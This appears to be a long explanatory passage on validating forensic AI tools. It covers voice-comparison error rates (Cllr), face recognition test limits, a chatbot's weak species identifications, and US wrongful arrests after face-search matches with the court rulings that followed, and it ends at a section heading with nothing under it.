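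### One voice comparison, from recordings to error rates

Voice examiners have worked out in detail how to test a system for a single case. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure that its thirteen authors and seven further supporters agreed on. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that followed this procedure in a real case, where the question was whether an unknown woman who had called several call centres was a particular known woman.

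The examiners began by deciding that the other people who might have been the caller were female speakers of Australian English, a group called the relevant population. They also noted that all the calls came from mobile phones, that the call centres had saved them in three compressed formats, and that the amount of usable speech varied from call to call.

Weber and colleagues then needed recordings of other women under the same conditions. A research database had 233 suitable women, each recorded at least twice, usually a week or more apart. These recordings were too clear, so they ran them through software that imitates a mobile network, a landline and each call centre's compression. They cut the recordings standing in for the unknown caller to between 5 and 180 seconds, and those standing in for the known woman to about two minutes.

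Recordings of 125 of the women trained the later stages of the system. Weber and colleagues used recordings of the other 108 both to convert scores into likelihood ratios (calibration) and to test the conversion (validation). Testing the system on the same speakers used to calibrate it would make the results look better than they should. To avoid this without splitting the 108 women into two sets, they recalibrated the system for every test pair. To test Anna's voice against Beth's, for example, they calibrated it on all the comparisons that involved neither woman.

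The test compared each of the 108 women's first recordings with the later recordings of all 108. This produced 108 comparisons of a woman with herself and 108 × 107 = 11,556 comparisons of two different women. A good system gives high likelihood ratios to the same-speaker pairs and low ones to the others.

A simple count of errors would treat a slightly wrong ratio and a wildly wrong one alike. The usual measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost or Cllr, penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

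Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs)

Here is an invented test with six pairs:

| True answer | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | 0.01 |
| Same speaker | 10 | 0.14 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 3 | 2.00 |

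The Cllr is 0.65, the mean of the average same-speaker penalty (0.58) and the average different-speaker penalty (0.72). A system that always gave a ratio of 1 would be no help in deciding, and its Cllr would be 1. If the last pair had received a ratio of 1,000 instead of 3, the Cllr would rise to 1.98, and the court would be better off without the system.

In the call-centre tests, the Cllr was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the format, with five seconds of speech from the unknown caller. It fell to between 0.12 and 0.15 with 30 seconds of speech, and to between 0.08 and 0.10 with 90 seconds. Longer recordings made little further difference. A voice examiner who reports one general accuracy figure without the length of the recording therefore leaves out something important.

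The tests also limit how strong a result the examiners can report. In one of the formats, five-second recordings supported ratios in the hundreds, and recordings of 30 seconds or more supported ratios in the thousands. In the consensus statement's example, a system's test ratios range from 1/1,000 to 100. If it then produces a ratio of 10,000 in the case, someone has probably made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong population.

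A lawyer can make a similar check with simple arithmetic. In a well-calibrated system, at most one pair of strangers in 1,000 should get a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more, which is about twelve of 11,556 pairs. If fifty pairs did, the system's ratios would be too high. But at most one pair in a million should get a ratio of a million or more, so 11,556 pairs are far too few to check a ratio that high. They also provide less information than 11,556 independent pairs would, because the same 108 women appear in all of them.

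Weber and colleagues compared the recordings from the case only after finishing the tests. They reported likelihood ratios within the range the tests supported.

### Where the examiner's judgement enters

The software does the comparison, but the examiner chooses what to compare the suspect with. According to Morrison and colleagues' consensus statement, the relevant population can be as small as one person. If the defence says that the caller was the suspect's sister, for example, a test on unrelated Australian women would be of little use, because sisters may sound much more alike than strangers do.

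The examiner also decides whether the test recordings are similar enough to those in the case. In the call-centre case, the test speech came from women chatting and exchanging information by phone. The lead examiner considered this similar enough to calls to a call centre, which Weber and colleagues acknowledge was a subjective judgement. The examiners also excluded poor-quality recordings from the evidence, along with passages where the speaker seemed agitated or raised her voice.

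The consensus statement recommends that examiners tell the court that such decisions are subjective and describe the test data in enough detail for a second examiner to disagree. It adds that examiners are less open to bias if they make these decisions before there is a result they could favour. As a further precaution, Weber and colleagues had one person prepare the unknown caller's recordings and another prepare the known woman's, so neither could form an opinion by ear. A third person checked both sets, two months apart. These measures reduce bias, but an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed could still choose a population that makes a strong result more likely.

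The consensus statement advises examiners to stop before comparing the recordings from the case if they can't find or produce suitable test data, or if the tests show that the system is poorly calibrated. Otherwise any Cllr below 1 is acceptable, even though a system with a Cllr of 0.95 is barely better than useless. The reasoning is that weak evidence can add up. Three independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27. That works for a court that treats a ratio of 3 as weak, but jurors who hear that "the voice software supported a match" may give it far more weight.

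### The argument over the "opacity myth"

Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed fifteen people from the American justice system: three laboratory managers, three prosecutors, three defence attorneys, three judges and three academics. In one question, they told the participants that AI methods are often "black boxes" even to their developers, whether or not the source code is available, and asked what they thought of using such methods in court.

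Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *The opacity myth*, objected that the question was leading and its premise false. They build forensic systems themselves and say they understand how their methods work: "They are technology. They are not magic." They consider these systems unusually transparent, because developers can share the data and software and describe the algorithms exactly. They argue that human judgement based on training and experience is opaque, and that examiners seldom test it under the conditions of a case.

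They also argue that a judge or jury needs to know whether someone has tested the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough, but doesn't need to understand the algorithm. They note that the admissibility rules in US federal courts and in England and Wales mention this kind of testing but not explainability. Durán and colleagues are more cautious about the law and note that the European right to a fair trial might require explainable methods.

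Swofford and Champod replied the same year in *Machine learning algorithms in forensic science* (2022). Much of the dispute depends on what "understand" means. Morrison and colleagues can explain how they trained a network, what each stage does and why they chose it. But the experiments on face embeddings showed that someone can know all this without knowing what a particular number in an embedding stands for, or why two particular people received a high score. Morrison and colleagues dismiss this deeper understanding as philosophical and irrelevant in practice, but it would matter in practice if a system had learned something that its tests didn't reveal.

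Their claim about transparency also fits their own open software much better than it fits the products most police forces buy. A customer of a closed product can't share its code or describe its algorithm, but may still be able to test it, and this is the strongest part of their argument. On a standard set of research recordings that reflect the conditions of a real case, the best commercial voice system and the open system of Weber and colleagues had the same Cllr, 0.208. The test showed as much about how often the closed system made mistakes under those conditions as it did about the open one.

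### What a good test result can miss

The most common problem is that the test data don't resemble the case. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, give several examples from face recognition. The US benchmark consists mostly of clear, still photographs, while street cameras record people in sunglasses, in bad light and in crowds. The UK laboratory test that London's police rely on for live face recognition had too few teenagers and no children under twelve, although officers have stopped schoolchildren because of matches. An independent review of the London trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. (Some of the other 34 may have been correct too.)

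A test can also fail to reveal that a system relies on the wrong feature. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. If the test photographs have the same pattern, the network will score very well. Similarly, if both recordings in every same-speaker pair of a voice test came from one phone, and the recordings in every other pair came from two, a system that recognised phones instead of people would get a perfect score.

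Weber and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this problem by running every woman's recordings through the same simulated phone network. But their test included no pairs of different women recorded on the same handset, which is what the case would involve if an unknown caller had borrowed the suspect's phone. The best protection is to test on data from a different source and to include pairs designed to expose a suspected shortcut, such as two people on the same phone, though this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

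Software updates can make the results of a good test obsolete. Customers of an online AI service may not know that the model has changed. An agency can keep a fixed set of known samples and test the system on them again after every update. If the results change, the old error rates no longer apply. Even if they don't, the update might have changed how the system handles samples unlike those in the set.

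Vendors who test their own products can choose favourable conditions, or keep adjusting the product until it does well on the test. Weber and colleagues were also testing their own system, and Morrison, one of the authors, directs a forensic company for which two others have worked. They disclosed this and, as a precaution, tried the system on men's voices first, so that they could fix problems without tuning it to the final test on women's voices. They also made the test recordings public so that others could repeat the work, which is impossible when a vendor publishes only a percentage.

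### What bad pictures do to a face search

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, measured how errors change as pictures get worse. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and repeatedly drew galleries of 167 from them. They used the ArcFace network, with its recommended threshold, to search each gallery with 167 pictures, about half of which showed someone in the gallery. They changed the contrast, brightness, blur, head angle or resolution of the search pictures step by step.

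The system missed more people as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were usually most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. This makes sense with a fixed threshold, because blur lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of true matches. But low contrast and too much brightness could also produce many false matches. The highest miss rates were about twenty times the highest false match rates.

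Cuellar and colleagues worry that false matches are most common on clear pictures, which investigators are least likely to question. The warning is fair, but a match from a clear picture isn't necessarily weaker evidence than one from a blurred picture, because clear pictures also produce more correct matches. The finding also depends on using a threshold. Many police searches don't use one, as described earlier, so a search with a blurred picture still returns a full list of candidates.

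Black women often had the highest rate of false matches, and Black and Asian women were generally the most likely to be missed. As the photographs got worse, the gap between groups in false matches narrowed and the gap in misses widened. An agency therefore can't estimate the error rate for bad photographs by adding a fixed allowance to the rate measured on good ones.

The experiment's search pictures were edited copies of pictures in the gallery, which made matching easier than in police work, where the two photographs are taken at different times. The faces were also artificial, the galleries were tiny, and each picture had only one flaw, while a frame from a street camera may be dark, blurred and taken from above. The experiment is good evidence about the direction in which errors change, but its error rates shouldn't be used in a case.

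Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that face recognition, even on bad pictures, is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite false positive rates of 0.0001 percent for face recognition and 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison. But the face recognition figure comes from one-to-one comparisons of good photographs. At that same rate, one in a million, each search in the earlier example produced ten wrong candidates.

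An agency with a difficult picture can still use their method. It can take two photographs of each of many people whose identities it knows, degrade one of each pair until it resembles the probe, and count the errors at its own threshold. Running clear voice recordings through a simulated phone network uses the same idea.

### Ten thousand animals and no option to leave one unnamed

In May 2026, a conservation group in Colombia used ChatGPT to help identify a small mammal photographed by an automatic camera. The chatbot suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon whose known range ends in Panama, although the prompt had mentioned Colombia. An expert identified the animal as an opossum.

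In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) ran a larger test, giving 10,000 photographs of species found in Colombia to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The photographs were divided equally among amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. The model had to name the family, genus and species and label its confidence high, medium or low. It named the correct species 9.5 percent of the time, from 2.6 percent for amphibians to 18.9 percent for reptiles. The sample deliberately gave obscure animals as much weight as familiar ones, so accuracy on everyday photographs would probably be higher. Newer models may also do better, but models from Anthropic and Google showed the same general pattern.

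The model did worst on species with few public photographs and on those that scientists had described recently. For species with some of the fewest public photographs, its estimated accuracy was 41 percent for mammals and between 6 and 12 percent for the other groups. A high average score on common animals is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify rare ones, which conservationists most need to get right.

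The model's confidence labels were of little help. It labelled 8,357 answers "medium" and only 154 "high". Since it got only 948 species right in total, at most 11 percent of the "medium" answers can have been correct. Anyone who read "medium confidence" as "probably right" would have been badly misled. This may be partly due to the instructions, which were to choose "low" or "medium" whenever the model was uncertain.

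Paez Salamanca also instructed the model never to leave a field blank, as a stress test, but he recommends allowing blanks in practice. A system should be able to abstain, either by leaving an animal unnamed or by stopping at the genus or family. It then names fewer animals but gets a larger share right. A system that gets 60 right when it names all 100 animals might get 45 right if it names only the 50 with the highest confidence and leaves the other 50 to an expert.

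Discarding low-confidence answers works only if the system's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. If Paez Salamanca had discarded every "low" answer, at most 11 percent of the remaining 8,511 would have been right. Identifying the animal only to family level doesn't always help either. In a typical mammal family, 31 percent of the wrong species answers named the right family. In a typical fish family, only 2 percent did, and 19 percent of the wrong answers named an animal that wasn't a fish.

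The AI may give a rare animal the name of a common relative, so an answer isn't safe to accept just because the named species is common and well photographed. The model's accuracy depends on the species actually in the picture, which the user doesn't know. One porcupine in the Colombian records belonged to a species that scientists had described only in 2025, and the AI gave it an older name that public sources still used.

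A better rule uses information from outside the model. If the named species doesn't live in the area, the user should reject the answer. This check would have caught the mistake about the opossum. If a rare or newly described relative lives there, the user should record only the genus and send the picture to an expert. Paez Salamanca also recommends expert review for any record that could affect a conservation decision.

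Face and voice examiners can abstain too. With a strict threshold, a face search can return nobody, and under the consensus statement, voice examiners should stop when they have no suitable test data. Abstaining also means that some real matches go unreported, as the British police found when they raised their threshold. An agency that counts only leads will see every abstention as a failure, so it should also count the wrong answers that abstaining prevented.

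### The chain of trust from developer to court

By the time a match reaches court, several people have relied on work they couldn't fully check:

| Who | What they can check | What they take on someone else's word |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The code, the training data and the results of the company's own tests | That the training data have the right labels and that customers will use the product as intended |
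| Independent tester | Error rates on samples of the tester's choosing | That the vendor sells the version it submitted, and what customers' samples look like |
| Agency | The version and settings it uses, and errors on its own known samples | How the vendor built and trained the system |
| Examiner | The samples in the case, and whether the test conditions resemble them | That the software does what its documentation describes |
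| Court | Whether anyone tested the system under similar conditions, and the examiner's qualifications | The test results, and often the judgement that the conditions were similar enough |

Durán and colleagues expect examiners to rely mainly on technical and scientific indicators, and courts mainly on societal ones. This division is realistic, since few judges could assess a Cllr. But certificates and peer-reviewed articles usually concern a method in general, so a judge can't learn from them whether the method works on five seconds of speech from a mobile phone. To find out, the judge has to ask the examiner the questions Morrison and colleagues propose about the test conditions and results.

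Important details can get lost as a result passes from one person to the next. A tester may report that, at one threshold, a system found the right person in 99 percent of searches using good pictures of people who were in the gallery. The agency might shorten this to "99 percent accurate", and the examiner might repeat that figure in court about a blurred picture of someone who may not be in the gallery at all. The court then hears a claim that no test supports, even though nobody has lied. The simplest remedy is for each person to pass on the full test report, not only the headline figure.

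Agencies also need to show testers what real pictures look like so that testers can choose realistic ones. Canmetin and colleagues call for independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments. They say research with such data is missing because it is so hard to do independently.

A long chain can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the agency, the examiner and the court may all be relying on a single test by the vendor. In the call-centre case, a second examiner used a checklist to confirm that the report covered every recommendation in the consensus statement. This was a useful check on the paperwork, but it would not have revealed that the test recordings were unlike the real calls. The second examiner would have had to listen to both or repeat the test with different recordings.

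## Finding evidence that does not come from the system

Validation tests measure how often a system makes mistakes, but they can't show whether a particular answer is one of them. For that, an investigator needs evidence from another source, such as a time card, a bank statement or a phone record. The investigator can get it without access to the model or cooperation from the vendor. In several wrongful arrests that followed face searches in the United States, such evidence already existed when police made the arrest.

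### Remove the match and see what is left

One way to test whether a case has independent support is to set the match aside and see what else ties the person to the event. This test also excludes any evidence that would probably look the same if the candidate were an innocent lookalike. An officer who sees a strong resemblance between the two pictures adds very little, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance.

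Police can keep evidence they found because of the match, such as the phone records that placed Detective Ford's candidate at the scene in the earlier example.

| Evidence | What to expect if the candidate is an innocent lookalike | Does it support the match independently? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer compares the pictures and sees a resemblance | The same result | No |
| A second face recognition system returns the same person | Often the same result | Only a little |
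| A witness picks the candidate from a lineup | Quite often the same result | Only a little |
| A witness's description from before the search | Height, scars or tattoos may not fit | Yes, if it covers more than the face |
| Phone, work or payment records | The person was usually somewhere else | Yes |
| Stolen goods in the person's home | Nothing there | Yes |

The test covers the event as well as the picture, because police can arrest the wrong person after a correct match. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how this happened to Nick, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville. During a sting operation, someone sent photographs of Nick to an officer posing as a child online. Police used face recognition to identify Nick correctly as the man in the photographs, but the sender had taken them from the internet to impersonate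 him. Apart from the match, nothing tied Nick to the messages, and even a perfect match could show only whose face the sender had used. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but by then the case had cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees.

### A regular customer who lived 300 miles away

The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows in detail how to apply the test. The main source is the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which its lawyers and a private firm filed for him in July. The complaint gives only Dillon's side and includes claims his lawyers believe but have not yet proved.

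Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, an officer watched the security footage and attached two photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe that the officer photographed the restaurant's computer screen with his phone, and that police later used these photographs in the face search instead of exporting a frame from the video. The man's face was in partial shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare and distorts the colours.

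The lead investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face recognition program had found what the investigator's notes call "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. As explained earlier, the figure doesn't mean a 93 percent chance that he was the man. The lawyers believe that the sergeant didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the picture was, and they found no sign that the investigator asked.

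Before the search, police had no reason to suspect Dillon. By mid-January, they had four other pieces of information:

- The restaurant's manager, who had worked that night, said the man was a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
- Automatic number plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
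- The manager picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and wrote that she was completely sure. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.

Some of this evidence is weak. A guilty man would probably deny everything too, and he could have travelled in someone else's car. The scar might have settled the matter if the footage was clear enough to show it. The manager's first statement is much stronger, because a man who normally fished off Florida's west coast six days a week could hardly be a regular at a restaurant five hours away.

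Her statement also undermines the lineup, which was the only evidence against Dillon apart from the match. She recognised the man because she had seen him in the restaurant several times. If Dillon was not a regular customer, she had picked the wrong photograph.

According to the complaint, the investigator's application for an arrest warrant included the 93 percent figure and the lineup result but left out the statement about a regular customer, the distance, Dillon's denial, the scar and the plate search. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charge in October.

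Other records might have identified the real culprit. The man collected his food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers think he had ordered online or through an app, which would normally require a payment method, phone number or email address. Older security footage might also have shown a regular customer's face more clearly. The lawyers believe police never asked for the order records or the older footage.

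The Jacksonville Beach police said only that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to go ahead. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment on a pending lawsuit, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). The sheriff had earlier said he would probably kick anyone out of his office who offered him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face database, said its results are never "matches" and the officer was wrong to rely solely on a search result.

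### Time cards and bank statements

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was also responsible for Jalil Richardson's arrest. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store's car park and then learned that it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that a face search using surveillance footage returned Richardson as an "85 percent match".

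Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. According to Dillon's complaint, Richardson was arrested in March 2026, about eleven months after the time cards were made. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Florida, and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup.

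Angela Lipps's bank records cleared her in a similar way. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran a face search for a woman who had withdrawn thousands of dollars with a fake military ID. The search returned Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, as a possible match. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then compared the video with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph, but this only checked the same resemblance again.

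Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. Her lawyer later produced bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and the case ended on Christmas Eve, after she had spent nearly six months in jail. Investigators could have tried to get those records before the arrest, because the bank already had them. West Fargo's police chief says the software found only a "potential suspect with similar features". Fargo's chief says his department doesn't use face recognition and would not have allowed it. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026.

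These records can be wrong about where someone was, since a colleague can stamp their time card or a relative can use their bank card. But police would need some evidence that this had happened before dismissing a record. The lack of an alibi is also not evidence of guilt, since many innocent people spend the evening at home and pay in cash.

### Why a lineup repeats the match

Suppose Adams commits a robbery, but his photograph isn't in the gallery, and the search returns Baker instead. Police put Baker's photograph in a lineup with five "fillers", people known to be innocent. Baker is there because the system rated his face the most similar to Adams's of any in the gallery, while police usually choose the fillers to look like Baker. The witness, who remembers Adams's face, will therefore often find Baker the most familiar.

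If police had suspected Baker because of his car, there would be no particular reason for him to look like Adams, so the witness's choice would be stronger evidence. But after a face search, the witness and the software may both be responding to the same resemblance. The ACLU says that in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the innocent candidate from a set of photographs.

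Police can make this worse by prompting the witness. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis. The probe image was a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The victim had a brain injury and repeatedly told police he couldn't remember his attackers. Body camera footage showed him favoring another man in the lineup, then wavering, until an officer encouraged him to consider things such as complexion and clothing. He then chose Gatlin, who spent about 17 months in jail. A judge later threw out the identification.

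A description from before the search is more useful, because the candidate's photograph can't have influenced it. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking committed when she was eight months pregnant. The victim hadn't mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit, but later picked Woodruff's old licence photograph from a lineup.

### How often witnesses choose the lookalike

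In July 2026, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues published *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, reporting what they describe as the first experiment on how gallery size affects a later lineup. They recruited 104 students and used police booking photographs of Black men, the largest group in their collection.

The researchers chose eight men to play the culprit. For each one, they used the ArcFace network to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images that didn't include him. The top result from each search became the innocent "suspect" in a lineup with five fillers. The fillers stayed the same whichever suspect was in the lineup. Another lineup contained the culprit himself.

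Each student learned a culprit's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a short break, the student saw the six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed him. Each student did this for six culprits.

| Person in the lineup with the fillers | Average similarity to the culprit | Students who chose that person | Students who chose a filler | Students who chose nobody |
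|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | – | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Top result from 500 images | 0.18 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Top result from 5,000 images | 0.25 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Top result from 24,000 images | 0.41 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students were more than twice as likely to choose the lookalike when he came from the largest gallery rather than the smallest. We can also use these figures to estimate how strong a witness's choice is as evidence. Students were about 6.7 times as likely to choose the culprit as the lookalike with the smallest gallery (55 percent against 8.2), but only 2.7 times as likely with the largest.

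Detective Ford's candidate from the earlier search of ten million faces had a 4.5 percent chance of being the right man. If a witness picks him from a lineup, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises that chance to about 11 percent. The phone record in the earlier example raised it to 98 percent. The lineup would probably be even weaker evidence in practice, because the best lookalike among ten million people should be a closer match than the best among 24,000.

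The experiment doesn't establish exactly how the risk grows with the size of the gallery. Expanding the gallery tenfold, from 500 to 5,000, raised the average similarity by 0.07 and hardly changed the students' choices. Making it about five times larger again raised the similarity by 0.16, although we would expect a smaller increase. The largest gallery came from a newer version of the photograph collection, and the researchers replaced two of the culprits when they tested it, which may explain part of the difference. It also supplied only six lookalikes, while the other two galleries supplied eight each, so one or two unusually good ones could have had a large effect.

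Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who chose someone rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between 6.2 and 5.4 was statistically significant, and the averages include students who chose fillers.

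Real witnesses may see a culprit briefly and look at a lineup months later, while these students studied several photographs and waited about a minute. Real galleries are also far larger. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, the search covered about 49 million photographs. It returned a list of 243 images, and an examiner chose the ninth. Choosing from such a list may not protect an innocent person, because the examiner, like the system, is looking for whoever most resembles the probe.

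Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect can't hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. They must therefore have independent evidence before the lineup, when it can still prevent a mistaken identification. According to the ACLU, Detroit now forbids arrests based only on a face search and a photo lineup.

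### What the courts have said

US police need probable cause to arrest someone or search a home. Roughly, this means enough facts to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime or that the search will find evidence of one. Courts apply a version of the remove-the-match test to warrants under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*. If a defendant shows that police knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get the warrant, the court sets that statement aside and asks whether the rest is enough. It can also ask whether the judge would still have found probable cause after seeing facts that police left out. But the court doesn't set aside an honest report of a match under this rule, even if the match is wrong.

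On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky issued the clearest ruling against relying on a match alone. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the background. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the cameras recorded his face clearly. A detective's face search matched him to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to the lawsuit, both were Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features and complexions differed. When seeking the warrant, the detective told the court he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and didn't mention face recognition. Police arrested Vizcay Osorio in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case that May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

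ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that police can't arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by and requests a warrant for the one it picks. He wrote that trusting face recognition without question is not very different in principle, although the technology is probably more reliable. The comparison is a good argument for checking a match, but it understates how much evidence a match can provide. The toy's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence at all, while a face match can be strong evidence and still leave the person probably innocent if the gallery is large.

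The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide it. At this stage the judge had to assume that Vizcay Osorio's account was true. The detective denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity if the evidence supports a different account.

A federal court dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. Her case differed from the Kentucky one because police also had the victim's choice from the lineup. If courts accept a lineup like that as separate support, a rule against arresting people on a match alone will do little to protect someone in Woodruff's position. Police had both a match and a witness in more than half of the known cases.

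The Ohio case of Qeyeon Tolbert is harder, because police had other evidence besides the match. After a murder in Cleveland in February 2024, cameras showed the killer going back towards a building on East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives saw a man with a similar build, hair, clothes and walk leave the same area and go to a shop. They sent pictures from the shop to a police intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a commercial face search engine. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Tolbert. Police learned that he was on parole at an apartment in that building, saw the man go in and out, and got a search warrant. They found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

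The warrant application said that the centre had provided "an identification". It didn't mention Clearview, the other people in the results or a disclaimer that the results were only leads. In January 2025, the trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and excluded the evidence found in the search.

The appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025 (Calabrese, *State v. Tolbert*, 2025). The trial judge had not decided whether the detective made false statements knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application was enough. The appeal court sent the case back for those findings, so it did not rule that the match justified the search. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a page from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, records a brief in a second appeal in April 2026. The state also brought that appeal, which suggests that the trial court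 had again ruled for Tolbert.

Without the match, police would still have had footage of the killer near the building and a similar-looking man going in and out of it. That may be enough to justify the search, although the defence says the video shows the killer entering a different building. Police got only the name of the man in the shop from the match. Detectives linked him to the killer through their own judgement of his build, hair, clothes and walk. The gun may turn out to be strong evidence against Tolbert, but it can't justify the warrant, because police found it afterwards.

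All three police forces accused of hiding or overstating a match had written warnings. Under Florence's policy, a match couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation, and Cleveland's detectives had the disclaimer. Jacksonville Beach required officers to make the agency's "own identity determination" but didn't specify what that involved, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a lineup was enough. A better policy would name the kinds of evidence that count and require officers to report any evidence against the match when they apply for a warrant.

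### Useful leads, and fifteen known mistakes

Face searches also help police find the right people. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, the police chief of Middleburg Heights describes a shoplifting case in which officers ran a face search on pictures from a shop's cameras. He says such results are "not evidence" and only give police direction, but that work that used to take weeks or months now takes minutes. Police arrested the suspect two weeks later, after he reportedly returned to the same shop in the same clothes. An innocent lookalike would be very unlikely to do that, so this arrest passes the remove-the-match test.

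We can't work out how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest from the number of known cases. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 in June 2026. Middleburg Heights alone ran 1,377 searches in 2025, and police forces were running about two million a year on Clearview by mid-2024. The tiny rate we would get by dividing 15 by the number of searches would be meaningless, because police may run several searches for one case and many searches lead to no arrest.

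The 15 also include only cases that became public. Some defendants never learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail. The ACLU's list of states with known cases doesn't include Kentucky, so it seems to omit Vizcay Osorio's case.

Some cases on the list are disputed, including that of Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, whom Phoenix police arrested for a 1998 murder after searches that returned 250 possible matches. His lawyers say that DNA, fingerprints and handwriting excluded him, according to ABC15's *ABOUT FACE*. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2025, but the police stand by their investigation. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of arrests that followed face searches and find out how many of those arrested were innocent.

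### How much of this was due to opacity?

The system's opacity probably made some of these mistakes more likely. The ACLU argues that an officer who receives a "93% match" from a system he can't inspect can't judge how reliable the figure is, and may trust it over his own doubts. But the investigator already knew that the man was a regular customer and that Dillon lived five hours away, and a complete explanation of the figure would not have included either fact.

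A short note with the search result would have helped more than a model whose workings were readable. From the note, the investigator could have learned how many candidates the search returned, how poor the picture was, and that the man might not be in the gallery. In Kentucky, if the lawsuit's description of the pictures is right, a careful look at the two faces would have been enough to reject the match. Checking Richardson's time cards and Lipps's bank records did not require understanding how the software worked.

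These cases may make wrong matches look easier to disprove than they usually are. We know about Dillon, Richardson and Lipps partly because each could show that they lived or worked hundreds of miles away. A man who lives two streets from the crime and was asleep at the time may have no record that clears him. If a witness then picks him from a lineup, he may have to challenge the search itself, and his lawyer can't do that without knowing how police carried it out.

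## Getting the records needed to challenge a match

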